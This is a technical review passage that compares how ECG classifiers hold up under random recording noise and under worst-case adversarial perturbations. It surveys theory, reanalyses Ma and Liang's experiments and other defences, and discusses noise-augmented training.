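*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compares the two kinds of robustness by the length of a change, the square root of the sum of its squared values, instead of by score shifts. It proves that the length of random noise a linear classifier tolerates is about √d times the length of the smallest harmful change. At an error rate of 1%, the exact ratio lies between 0.31√d and 1.07√d.

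They checked this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 5s. On average, a deliberately chosen change of length 0.08 was enough to reverse its answer, while it tolerated random noise of length 0.97, about 12 times as long. Two more flexible classifiers were more robust to both, but the ratio stayed between 10 and 12.

Franceschi and colleagues extended the result to other kinds of noise. For uniform noise with a limit on each sample, their theorem has this form:

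tolerated noise level ÷ smallest harmful noise level = c × ‖w‖₁ ÷ ‖w‖₂

The value of c lies between two bounds that depend only on the accepted error rate. At a 1% error rate, c is about 0.74 when the classifier uses many samples. A linear heartbeat classifier with equal-sized weights therefore tolerates random noise about ten times as large as the smallest worst-case change. If the classifier relies on a single sample, it tolerates random noise only slightly larger than that change, because the noise can't cancel out across samples.

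Their theorem for Gaussian noise allows any pattern of correlation between samples, described by a covariance matrix Σ that lists how each pair of samples varies together. With Σ scaled so that the noise has an average squared length of 1 before the researcher turns it up or down, the result is:

tolerated noise length ÷ smallest harmful length = c′ × ‖w‖₂ ÷ ‖√Σ w‖₂

At an error rate of 1%, c′ lies between 0.33 and 1.10 according to the theorem, and c′ is 0.43 for an exactly linear classifier. The fraction after c′ can serve as a safety factor, and it equals √d for white noise.

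Both theorems carry over to a neural network if its decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input. Franceschi and colleagues define "nearly flat" with two parallel planes. If the nearest boundary point lies at distance r, the network must correctly classify every input on the near side of a plane at (1 − γ)r and misclassify every input beyond a plane at (1 + γ)r. The bounds then widen by the same factors, and the gradient at the nearest boundary point replaces the weights. The condition must hold throughout the region that the tolerated noise reaches, which for a long recording extends dozens of times farther than r.

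The theory predicted how much uniform noise VGG-19, an image network, tolerated in a test on 200 photographs, even though the network is far from linear overall. This suggests that real boundaries can be flat enough for the theory to apply. Franceschi and colleagues did not test ECG classifiers, whose inputs and weights have a different structure.

### Coloured noise and the shrinking safety factor

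Most ECG artefacts are coloured rather than white noise, meaning that their power is concentrated in part of the spectrum. A ten-second lead sampled 500 times a second has d = 5,000 dimensions, because each of its 2,500 frequencies, spaced 0.1 Hz apart, has independent sine and cosine components. A band 10 Hz wide contains 100 frequencies and therefore 200 dimensions.

Suppose the noise spreads its power evenly over m dimensions, and let s be the share of the classifier's squared weights that falls in them. The safety factor in Franceschi and colleagues' theorem then becomes:

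safety factor = √(m ÷ s)

For a classifier that relies only on the band where the noise lies, s is 1:

| Noise in a ten-second lead | Dimensions | Safety factor if the classifier uses only that band |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 5,000 | 71 |
| Noise in a 10 Hz band | 200 | 14 |
| Drift up to 0.5 Hz | 10 | 3.2 |
| Hum at one frequency | 2 | 1.4 |

Noise in the classifier's 10 Hz band is therefore as harmful as white noise with five times the amplitude, or 25 times the power. In real recordings, some tremor and motion artefact also falls in the band from 5 to 15 Hz, which contains much of the QRS complex.

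Hum shows how much depends on the weights. If a classifier has no weight at 50 Hz, hum has no effect on its score at any amplitude. If just 1% of its squared weights lie there, the safety factor is 14, and hum is five times as harmful as white noise of equal power. The break-even share is only 0.04%. (These figures are approximate, since real hum has a steadier height than Gaussian noise.)

If the weights point in a random direction, as Franceschi and colleagues assumed, s equals m ÷ d and the safety factor is again √d for any band. An ECG classifier's weights are not random, so a good score under white noise cannot show that the classifier would still work when a patient trembles, even though the tremor is not chosen to cause an error.

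### Do both kinds of error have one cause?

Ford and colleagues interpret the same geometry differently. They argue that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because a classifier that makes some errors under random noise must also misclassify some inputs close to the clean one.

Their argument starts from a flat boundary and white Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many samples the input has. If a share μ of noisy copies ends up on the wrong side, the distance to the boundary must be:

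distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so μ = 1% gives −2.33. In the paper's example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of about 0.23. For a small colour photograph stored as 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy at that σ lies 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far away.

They tested the formula on image classifiers. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line, whether the network had trained on clean images, noisy images or adversarial examples. Training with noise mainly raised the tolerated σ, and adversarial training mainly raised the distance to the nearest error, though each improved both.

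A second result does not assume a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for any classifier that errs on a share μ of noisy copies, at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This applies to the noisy copies themselves, so it is relevant to medicine, where every recording already contains some noise.

Ford and colleagues' case is strong for white noise, and it agrees with the √d gap. Both tests measure the distance to the same boundary, but on very different scales. If a linear heartbeat classifier with equal-sized weights makes 1% errors under uniform noise at ε = 0.1, its nearest error requires a change of only about 0.01 per sample. For a 12-second CPSC2018 recording, 1% errors at ε = 0.01 imply an error at about 0.00006 per sample, or 0.06 µV if the R peak is 1 mV high. A recorder that stores voltages in steps of 5 µV could not represent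 that change.

The flat-boundary formula can still overestimate the distance to the nearest error. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246. A search for that label found an error at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an image classified as another animal at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. Ford and colleagues also report that adversarial training made a digit classifier more resistant to small chosen changes but not to noise, which they attribute to a boundary that is not flat.

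Structured noise weakens the link further, because the formula assumes noise of equal strength in every direction. Noise confined to one frequency band tests only the part of the weights inside that band. A classifier might make no errors under hum because it ignores 50 Hz, but it could still be close to an error at 10 Hz. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, the link failed on images with severely reduced contrast, where an adversarially trained network was 55% accurate and an ordinary one was 85% accurate. Lowering the contrast changes many pixels together, much as drift moves many samples of a trace together.

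A noise test that finds no errors also gives only limited evidence about the worst case. A run of 1,000 correct noisy copies establishes an error rate of at most 0.3%, which puts the nearest error at least 2.75σ away if the boundary is flat. A million correct copies raise that distance only to about 4.5σ. For the heartbeat classifier under uniform noise at ε = 0.1, these distances correspond to worst-case changes of about 0.012 and 0.019 per sample. Even a million correct copies would not rule out errors in the remaining four fifths of the permitted range, and if the boundary is not flat, they would guarantee nothing about the worst case.

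Special sampling methods can measure the probability of much rarer errors. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reviews several, including adaptive multi-level splitting. In this method, a program keeps the noisy copies closest to an error, generates new copies around them, and repeats until it reaches errors. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives the probability of an error. This improves the estimate of noise robustness, but the estimate still applies only to the chosen noise.

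### Experiments on whether the two properties are one

By definition, if no change within ε causes an error, uniform noise within ε cannot cause one either, but the reverse does not follow. Zhang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in PRBench, a comparison of 229 image classifiers. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to random noise with little or no extra effort, while training aimed at random noise improved adversarial robustness much less.

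The gap can be almost total. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trained the same network on small photographs in several ways. Their own method, PAT, trains on adversarial examples but gives the most extreme ones less weight. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correct under random noise, scale 0.1 | Correct under random noise, scale 0.2 |
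|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.8 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 16.4 |
| FGSM examples | 87.2 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 59.9 |
| PGD examples | 82.0 | 45.8 | 95.3 | 77.0 |
| PAT | 82.4 | 32.5 | 95.5 | 80.6 |

Some noise figures exceed the clean accuracy, so they presumably cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The network trained on FGSM examples classified nearly 89% of noisy copies correctly, but almost no images under PGD. Training on PGD examples gave the better worst-case result and PAT gave the better noise result, so which network is better depends on the test.

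In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They used photographs and ten perturbations, including rotation, blur, changes in brightness and a small periodic pattern that imitates electrical interference. Only one of the ten was white noise, so their conclusion conflicts less with Ford and colleagues' than it appears to. Robustness did carry over from one irregular noise to another. A network trained on Gaussian noise kept 98% of its clean accuracy under two other kinds of random pixel noise, while an ordinary network kept 79% and 87%.

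Another experiment separates errors on realistic inputs from errors on inputs that would never occur naturally. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A program generated the curves, so they had 66 million labelled examples and could recalculate the true answer after any change to a curve. The network reached 98.75% accuracy. Changing individual pixels with PGD cut this to 12.86%, but a search for errors among valid curves cut it only to 94.8%. Training on images with Gaussian noise removed about 90% of the pixel-level errors.

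This result partly supports Ford and colleagues' argument, since training with random noise helped against adversarial changes. The experiment also shows that a vast supply of clean data does not remove adversarial errors. For ECGs, the equivalent of a valid curve would be any trace that a heart and a set of electrodes could produce, including one with artefacts. No program can yet generate all such traces with labels known to be correct, so researchers cannot repeat the experiment in this form.

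### Why worst-case results matter without an attacker

A worst-case test can reveal which features a classifier depends on, even though people rarely tamper with ECGs. Han and colleagues point out that doctors use coarse features, such as the interval between R peaks and the shape of the P wave, which small changes barely affect. If a change of a hundredth of the QRS height reverses a diagnosis, the network must be using finer features. A new brand of recorder or a different filter may alter these too. The test therefore gives reason for concern about new equipment, but it doesn't measure how often that equipment would cause errors.

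Some structured changes come from software with a legitimate purpose. *ECGGuard* (2026) concerns watermarks, hidden patterns that identify where a recording came from. A learned watermark extends across the whole signal and can alter the features a classifier uses even when the SNR is high. The paper therefore recommends measuring the watermark's effect on each diagnosis, especially the rare ones, in patients whose recordings were not used to train the classifier.

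A worst-case test also needs no assumption about the distribution of the noise. If no perturbation below ε makes a classifier err, then hum, tremor and drift below ε won't either. In practice this protection is limited. The 0.13 mV that Ma and Liang allow for heartbeats is above the 0.1 mV amplitude of typical hum from poorly matched electrodes, but an electrode motion artefact of 5 to 10 mV is roughly 40 to 80 times that limit.

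Deliberate tampering is also possible. Han and colleagues mention insurance fraud, biased clinical trials and attacks on devices such as pacemakers. In the journal version of their paper, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, they urge particular care where someone has an incentive to cause a wrong diagnosis. Ma and Liang object that US regulators have cleared neural networks for ECG analysis while neglecting their vulnerability to adversarial attack.

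The main reason for doubt is that the attack is hard to carry out. According to the Medical Xpress article *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), Han's team acknowledged that a hacker would need direct access to the data, though they still wanted such software tested before approval. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), by Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, describes a device that injected perturbations into an ECG sensor's readings. It changed the diagnosis in 3 to 5 of 40 attempts over two minutes. This low rate is better evidence about tampering at the sensor than about tampering with a hospital's records, because an attack on a stored file avoids the difficulties of timing and hardware.

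Zhao considers worst-case tests often unnecessary where nobody is trying to cause harm. He treats adversarial robustness as a matter of security and noise robustness as a matter of safety, because safety engineers need to know whether the failure rate stays below an acceptable threshold. A noise test can measure that rate if its noise matches the noise in use, but a worst-case test cannot. Theoretical results in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) show that requiring worst-case robustness can lower accuracy on clean inputs and require arbitrarily many training examples. They also show that, for some problems, a classifier can withstand all but a tiny share of random perturbations while almost entirely avoiding both drawbacks.

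*SCAR* (2025) raises the opposite objection, that the usual perturbations are too small. It describes changes limited to about 10 µV as clinically irrelevant and proposes larger ones that reshape a healthy trace to resemble disease, for use as a stress test or as extra training data. But the same trace could mislead a doctor, so such a test drops the assumption behind both definitions of robustness, that the correct reading stays the same after the change.

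## The same ECG models under random and worst-case noise

Most direct comparisons of random and worst-case noise use photographs. Ma and Liang ran the fullest comparison for ECGs. They trained networks in four ways on each of two datasets, then tested them with PGD, uniform noise, and the smooth attack that Han and colleagues designed for ECGs. The ranking of the networks changed a great deal between tests.

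### Networks and training methods

The models for single heartbeats from MIT-BIH were the 30-layer convolutional network of Kachuee and colleagues and an eight-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler design in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. A new convolutional network for the twelve-lead recordings of CPSC2018 ignores padding and averages its features over time, so it can handle recordings of different lengths.

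Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class:

standard loss = −log(probability of the correct class)

Adversarial training runs PGD on the training examples and gives the clean and perturbed copies equal weight:

adversarial loss = ½ × standard loss on the clean signal + ½ × standard loss on the perturbed signal

Ma and Liang used 10 PGD steps per heartbeat and 20 per CPSC2018 recording, compared with 100 in the final test. They considered it cheating to train and test with the same settings, and tuning with 100 steps would have taken 27.5 days on their hardware. On CPSC2018, adversarial training at first failed to converge. They solved this by training on clean signals alone for ten passes through the data, then gradually raising the noise level.

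The Jacobian penalty discourages the network from reacting strongly to any small change. The Jacobian lists how fast each logit changes when each sample of the signal changes:

Jacobian loss = standard loss + λ × √(sum of the squares of all these rates)

The noise-to-signal penalty is Ma and Liang's own method. The worst-case shift in the correct class's score z is proportional to ‖w‖₁, where w are the network's weights near the signal, so they penalise the ratio R = ‖w‖₁ ÷ |z|:

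noise-to-signal loss = squared error + margin loss + β × log(1 + R)

The squared error pushes the correct logit towards 1 and the others towards 0. The margin loss penalises any wrong class whose logit comes within 1 of the correct class's logit. Misclassified signals contribute only a squared error.

The noise-to-signal penalty directly targets worst-case changes. The Jacobian penalty sums the squares of the Jacobian's entries. This sum determines how much white noise typically shifts the model's output, so the penalty is closer to a defence against random noise.

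Ma and Liang chose λ, β and the training noise level using their combined score, the square root of the product of clean accuracy and average accuracy under PGD. The CPSC2018 validation set had only 45 recordings, so each one accounted for 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. Results were erratic even on the heartbeat data, which had 17,511 validation examples. The convolutional network's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.05 was 74%, 87%, 77% and 81% for β = 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Much of this variation probably comes from differences between training runs, so a gap of a few points between two networks is weak evidence that one training method is better.

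### Results on single heartbeats

These are the percent accuracies of the convolutional network on the MIT-BIH test set. The number after "adversarial" is the noise level used in training.

| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.05 | Uniform, ε = 0.05 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Uniform, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 | Uniform, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.83 | 1.56 | 93.18 | 0.00 | 91.96 | 0.00 | 74.31 |
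| Adversarial, 0.1 | 91.17 | 82.69 | 91.10 | 64.74 | 91.10 | 0.06 | 89.17 |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 91.91 | 58.69 | 86.30 | 45.75 | 85.69 | 0.40 | 85.11 |
| Adversarial, 0.3 | 93.23 | 14.49 | 92.40 | 13.48 | 89.83 | 0.40 | 81.47 |
| Jacobian | 88.53 | 74.52 | 88.12 | 50.11 | 87.79 | 0.00 | 85.68 |
| Noise-to-signal | 93.33 | 86.00 | 92.47 | 72.36 | 91.08 | 22.02 | 72.47 |

At ε = 0.05, uniform noise lowered the standard network's score by less than one point, while PGD left it with almost no correct answers. The rank correlation between the two tests at this noise level was −0.20 across the six networks, so the noise test did not help identify the networks that withstood PGD.

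Ma and Liang noted that the standard network was the most accurate under uniform noise up to ε = 0.1, and concluded that adversarial robustness slightly reduces accuracy on noisy signals. But the standard network was also the most accurate on clean signals, and its lead shrank as the noise grew. It led the network trained adversarially at 0.1 by 2.7 points on clean signals and by 0.9 points at ε = 0.1, but trailed it by 15 points at ε = 0.3. Between clean signals and ε = 0.3, the standard network lost 19.5 points and the adversarially trained one lost 2.0. For this network, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy but improved tolerance of strong random noise.

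The 0.9-point lead is also very small for this test set. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) lists 18,118 N beats and only 162 F beats in the same test data. In Ma and Liang's balanced test set, each F beat therefore counts about 112 times and moves the overall accuracy by 0.12 points, so seven F beats could account for the whole lead.

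At ε = 0.3, the noise-to-signal network was the most accurate under PGD and the least accurate under uniform noise. The PGD figure has little practical meaning because people can hardly recognise the heartbeats after a perturbation that large, but the reversal shows how much the models' ranking can differ between the two tests. The Jacobian network lost only 2.9 points to uniform noise at this level, as expected from its penalty.

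The MLP results were similar. With standard training, the MLP scored 1.86% under PGD and 91.52% under uniform noise at ε = 0.05. Under uniform noise at ε = 0.3, its score fell to 69.36%, while the MLP trained adversarially at ε = 0.1 scored 86.38%.

### Results on twelve-lead recordings

On CPSC2018, the more strongly a network was trained against PGD, the worse it did under uniform noise. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 450 test recordings.

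| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.05 | Smooth attack, ε = 0.05 | Uniform, ε = 0.05 | Uniform, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.56 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 8.00 | 75.11 | 56.67 |
| Adversarial, 0.01 | 82.67 | 63.56 | 6.89 | 46.44 | 80.22 | 70.00 |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 73.11 | 57.33 | 39.56 | 19.56 | 58.67 | 55.56 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 62.89 | 50.67 | 42.89 | 16.22 | 48.89 | 42.67 |
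| Jacobian | 82.22 | 67.33 | 19.56 | 78.67 | 80.93 | 76.68 |
| Noise-to-signal | 83.33 | 67.33 | 14.89 | 80.00 | 83.33 | 78.22 |

At ε = 0.05, the network trained adversarially at that same ε is more accurate than the standard network under PGD (39.56% to 0.00%) but less accurate under uniform noise (58.67% to 75.11%). The gap under noise is 74 recordings, too many to attribute to the small test set. The adversarially trained network was already 29 recordings behind on clean signals, so the noise accounts for the other 45.

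The network trained adversarially at 0.01 beat the standard network in every column, including both for uniform noise, so adversarial training doesn't always weaken a network against random noise. On this dataset, it weakened networks when the training noise level was five to ten times 0.01, the level at which people start to notice the perturbation.

Ma and Liang suggested another explanation, which is that adversarially trained networks resist only the kind of attack used in training, while the two penalties are not tied to any attack. Results from the smooth attack support this for the networks trained at 0.05 and 0.1. The smooth attack reduced their accuracy to less than half of what PGD left, although it was much weaker than PGD against the standard network at ε = 0.01 (55.33% accuracy under the smooth attack, 0.44% under PGD). The heartbeat results do not support the explanation as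 a general rule, because the convolutional network trained at 0.1 resisted the smooth attack and uniform noise as well as PGD.

Under uniform noise, the standard network's accuracy declined steadily, from 80% on clean signals to 75%, 69%, 63% and 57% as ε rose to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The network trained on PGD examples at ε = 0.05 dropped from 73% to 59% at the first noise level and then barely changed. This suggests that it reacts to the presence of noise, whatever its strength. One possible cause is that every perturbed training example contained a pattern computed from the correct label. A network can learn to infer the label from such patterns, and random noise would then mislead it. Ma and Liang's experiments cannot confirm this, but training on a mixture of PGD examples and random noise would test it.

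### Signs that PGD missed harmful changes

The smooth attack also shows that some of the PGD scores are too high. Its perturbations stay within ε, the same limit PGD uses, so a recording misclassified under the smooth attack at ε = 0.05 is not robust at that level, even if PGD found no error. The network trained at 0.05 scored 39.56% under PGD and 19.56% under the smooth attack, so its adversarial robustness at that level is at most 19.56%. Its lead over the standard network, which scored zero, is therefore at most half of what the PGD scores suggest. The MLP trained adversarially at 0.1 on heartbeats also scored lower under the smooth attack at ε = 0.05, with 49.30% compared with 73.40% under PGD.

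An earlier paper, *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification* (Ma and Liang, 2020), gives reason for similar caution about the noise-to-signal penalty. At ε = 0.1, an MLP trained with this penalty was 69% accurate after 20 PGD steps and 61% accurate after 100. Its accuracy fell to about 51% under SPSA, an attack that needs no access to the network's weights. At each step, SPSA estimates how to change the signal to cause an error by classifying 2,048 random variations of it. SPSA has less information than PGD, so it should not find more errors if PGD works properly. Because SPSA is slow, the test covered only the first 162 beats of each class, and part of the difference may come from the choice of beats.

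### Recomputing the combined scores

Ma and Liang condense each test into the combined score. For heartbeats, one can reproduce their scores from the listed accuracies by averaging up to ε = 0.1 in both tests. For CPSC2018, the PGD scores average up to ε = 0.01, but the uniform-noise scores cover a much wider range. Averaging the listed noise accuracies up to 0.3, with straight lines between the measured points, does not reproduce the published figures:

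| Training (CPSC2018, uniform noise) | Published score | Recomputed up to ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.95 | 73.0 |
| Adversarial, 0.01 | 75.40 | 79.3 |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 63.60 | 65.1 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 51.95 | 54.0 |
| Jacobian | 79.48 | 80.8 |
| Noise-to-signal | 79.92 | 82.4 |

Every published score is lower, as expected if the average included stronger noise. Ma and Liang (2020) had tested the same network design with uniform noise up to at least ε = 0.6 in *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*. If the later scores also include noise up to 0.6, the standard network must have averaged about 49% between 0.3 and 0.6, which is plausible given its 57% at 0.3. The implied averages for the other five networks are equally plausible, so the inclusion of stronger noise is the most likely explanation.

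All six networks were more accurate under uniform noise than under PGD at both noise levels that the two tests share, 0.05 and 0.1. Ma and Liang found it surprising that the adversarially trained networks did worse under uniform noise, but the combined scores for the two tests cover different ranges of noise. The network trained at 0.01, for example, has a combined score of 78.74 under PGD, averaged over levels up to 0.01, and 75.40 under uniform noise, probably averaged over levels up to 0.6.

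The summary for the heartbeat network lists scores of 85.66 under PGD and 92.65 under uniform noise for adversarial training, but no single adversarially trained network achieved both. The network trained at a noise level of 0.1 scored 85.66 under PGD and 91.16 under uniform noise, while the one trained at 0.3 scored 54.66 and 92.65.

The CPSC2018 noise results have smaller irregularities. The Jacobian network's accuracies of 80.93% and 78.34% do not match a whole number of recordings out of 450, unless they are averages over several draws of noise. The table of F1 scores under noise repeats the standard network's accuracies. The ranking by accuracy is probably sound where the gaps are large, but the F1 scores add no independent support for it.

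### How far the noise test reaches

The 2020 paper on twelve-lead recordings describes noise above ε = 0.01 as unrealistic in ECG signals. But hum from poorly matched electrodes is typically about ten times as large, so real recordings often exceed that limit. The later test with uniform noise from 0.05 to 0.3 is therefore closer to realistic amplitudes.

The 2020 and 2021 papers did not test recorded muscle noise, drift or electrode motion, and uniform noise is a poor imitation of most of these. The scores only measure performance under white noise, so a hospital would need a further test to learn whether the noise-to-signal network still performs best when a patient moves. On CPSC2018, Ma and Liang found that this network did well at lower noise levels but its accuracy fell sharply beyond ε = 0.4, while the Jacobian network was still more than 70% accurate at 0.6. They suspected that the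 noise-to-signal penalty fails at high noise because it assumes that the weights w stay the same when noise is added.

### Newer studies with both tests

Few recent ECG studies run both kinds of test on the same network. Chen and colleagues did so for CASLCNet, a convolutional network with two additions. It learns which internal features matter for each class and suppresses the others, and its final layers limit how far a change in the features can move the output. They trained it on PGD examples with extra weight on the signals it got wrong. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

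| Test | MIT-BIH, ε = 0.1 | CPSC2018, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.44 | 84.89 |
| White noise | 91.58 | 84.89 |
| FGSM (one step) | 89.56 | 86.67 |
| MI-FGSM (100 steps) | 88.43 | 61.33 |
| PGD (100 steps) | 85.26 | 84.89 |
| Smooth attack (100 steps) | 89.63 | 85.11 |

The heartbeat result agrees with Ma and Liang. White noise lowered the network's score by less than one point, and PGD lowered it by seven. The gap is much smaller than for a network with standard training because this network's training included PGD examples.

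On CPSC2018, PGD appears to have failed as an attack. It left the accuracy at 84.89%, the same as on clean signals, and FGSM raised it. MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next, reduced the accuracy by 24 points within the same limit, so the network's accuracy under worst-case noise at ε = 0.01 is at most 61.33%. Ma and Liang's noise-to-signal network kept a higher accuracy, 67.33%, under PGD, although MI-FGSM might have lowered that figure too.

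This problem is not visible in the combined scores. Chen and colleagues report 83.01 for CASLCNet under PGD on CPSC2018 and 46.99 for the noise-to-signal network, which they present as an improvement of more than 30%. They average over perturbations up to ε = 0.1, whereas Ma and Liang stopped at 0.01. Over the shorter range, CASLCNet scores about 85 and the noise-to-signal network about 80, and the CASLCNet score still comes from a PGD attack that missed many errors.

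The white-noise result on CPSC2018 is also not very informative, because noise at ε = 0.01 is only slightly stronger than the noise from a typical electrode. Chen and colleagues ran the white-noise test on only one network design, so their study cannot show whether several networks would rank differently under white noise than under attacks.

### Studies with only one kind of test

Other recent defences have been tested only against attacks. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang combined several networks that rely on different features, for instance by giving each one a different band of frequencies. They tested these ensembles with PGD and the smooth attack and left noise corruption to future work. Their results confirm that adversarial training can substantially lower clean accuracy on long recordings. On CPSC2018, it reduced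 an ensemble's clean accuracy from 80.28% to 58.37%, while raising its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.05 from 13.46% to 21.75%. On single-lead recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet competition, clean accuracy hardly changed, from 83.82% to 83.35%. Ma and Liang similarly found that strong adversarial training did the most damage on the twelve-lead data.

*CPR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) tested several defences against the smooth attack on PTB-XL. The attack reduced an undefended network's F1 score from 0.796 to 0.532. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a recording and takes a vote on their classifications, raised the score under attack to 0.632. Training on the smooth attack raised it to 0.712. Adding random noise therefore helped against worst-case changes, but the experiment did not test either defence on recording noise.

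*Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) compares the noise-to-signal and Jacobian penalties with a method that combines adversarial training and distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The combined method did best under the attacks, particularly PGD at low noise levels. This comparison lets another group's results be checked against Ma and Liang's ranking, but only under worst-case noise.

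*SCAR* tests universal perturbations, which lie between random noise and a normal attack. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier when added to many different recordings. Changes of about 10 µV were too small to work because heartbeats vary so much between people. Larger patterns succeeded 82% of the time on the network used to design them and 58% of the time on another network. Recording noise also arises without knowledge of the particular heartbeat, so the failure at 10 µV is mildly reassuring, although a universal pattern, unlike noise, depends on knowledge of a classifier.

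Several studies test robustness to noise, drift or missing leads but not to attacks, including those by Jia and colleagues and by Ashhad and colleagues, and those on DeepArrhythmia and DCGCNet. Jia and colleagues attribute their model's resistance to its construction, since they used no adversarial training or noise augmentation. That may be right for the disturbances they tried, but Ma and Liang's standard network also resisted mild white noise without special training, and PGD defeated it almost completely.

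Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, used adversarial training to help detect weak pumping of the heart's main chamber in children when few labelled ECGs are available. Their perturbations alter a compressed representation of the ECG, which keeps the altered trace closer to a plausible one. A standard network reached an AUROC of 0.94 when trained on all 124,265 ECGs and 0.88 when trained on a tenth of them. Adversarial training on that tenth brought the AUROC to within 0.03 of the full-data network's. In patients with pacemakers, it raised the AUROC for detecting the most severe weakness from 0.59 to 0.67.

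Yang and colleagues measured these gains on ordinary hospital recordings, which contain whatever noise the electrodes picked up. They did not sort the recordings by noise or attack the trained network, so their result shows that adversarial examples can make up for scarce data but doesn't measure robustness to recording noise or to adversarial perturbation.

*RobustSeiz* (2026), a study of brain recordings, comes closer to the design that ECG research needs. It tests the same four detectors of epileptic seizures in electroencephalograms (EEGs) against simulated recording problems, noise and an FGSM attack. Accuracy on clean recordings did not predict which detectors were robust. The attack takes only one step, because iterative attacks would have needed about eight times as much computation, and the paper warns that one detector's good result may reflect gradients that give the attack no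 useful direction. One-step attacks can be misleading, as in Chen and colleagues' CPSC2018 results, where FGSM caused no harm but MI-FGSM caused a great deal.

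## Training and denoising against recording noise

Developers can protect an ECG classifier from recording noise in two main ways. They can add noise to the training recordings, which is called noise augmentation, or they can put a denoiser, a separate network that estimates the clean trace, in front of a classifier trained on clean signals. Neither method searches for worst-case changes as PGD training does, and the experiments on both measure robustness to noise, not to attack.

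### Training on noise in four frequency bands

Khunte and colleagues wanted to detect a weak left ventricle from lead I alone, because watches and handheld recorders usually provide that lead. The left ventricle is the heart's main pumping chamber, and the study counted it as weak if it ejected less than 40% of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to find this condition. The team paired 385,601 ten-second ECGs from 116,210 patients at Yale-New Haven Hospital with scans made within 15 days. They subtracted a one-second running median from each trace to remove drift, and split the patients into 85% for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing.

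Two models with the same seven-layer convolutional design were trained, a standard one on the original recordings and a noise-adapted one on recordings with added noise. The noise came from five minutes of Gaussian noise filtered into four bands: 3–12, 12–50, 50–100 and 100–150 Hz. Each time the program loaded a training ECG for the noise-adapted model, it picked one band and added a random ten-second stretch of that noise at an SNR of 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25.

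These SNRs are plain ratios, not decibels. An SNR of 0.5 means twice as much noise as signal, or −3 dB if the ratio compares powers. Reading it as 0.5 dB makes the test seem milder than it was.

The test noise came from four recordings that were not used to train either model. Three were the MIT-BIH records of electrode motion, muscle noise and baseline wander. The fourth was a 30-second trace made with a KardiaMobile 6L, a handheld recorder. The team split that trace into its frequencies, treated the strong ones as heartbeat and kept the weak ones as noise. This procedure probably discards strong hum and drift along with the heartbeat, and it may keep faint parts of the QRS complex. The extracted noise therefore resembles a steady background more than the noise from a slipping electrode.

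| Noise added at SNR 0.5 | AUROC, standard | AUROC, noise-adapted | Specificity, standard | Specificity, noise-adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.688 | 0.676 |
| Portable device | 0.723 | 0.871 | 0.132 | 0.523 |
| Electrode motion | 0.792 | 0.858 | 0.079 | 0.395 |
| Muscle noise | 0.807 | 0.871 | 0.210 | 0.608 |
| Baseline wander | 0.802 | 0.883 | 0.158 | 0.634 |

Both models had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean recordings, so training with noise did not reduce performance there. With portable-device noise at an SNR of 0.5, the noise-adapted model had an AUROC of 0.87 and the standard model 0.72. At an SNR of 2, the difference was smaller, with AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.834. When portable-device noise was mixed in equal parts with one of the MIT-BIH noises, the noise-adapted model stayed at 0.86 or above, while the standard model fell as low as 0.77.

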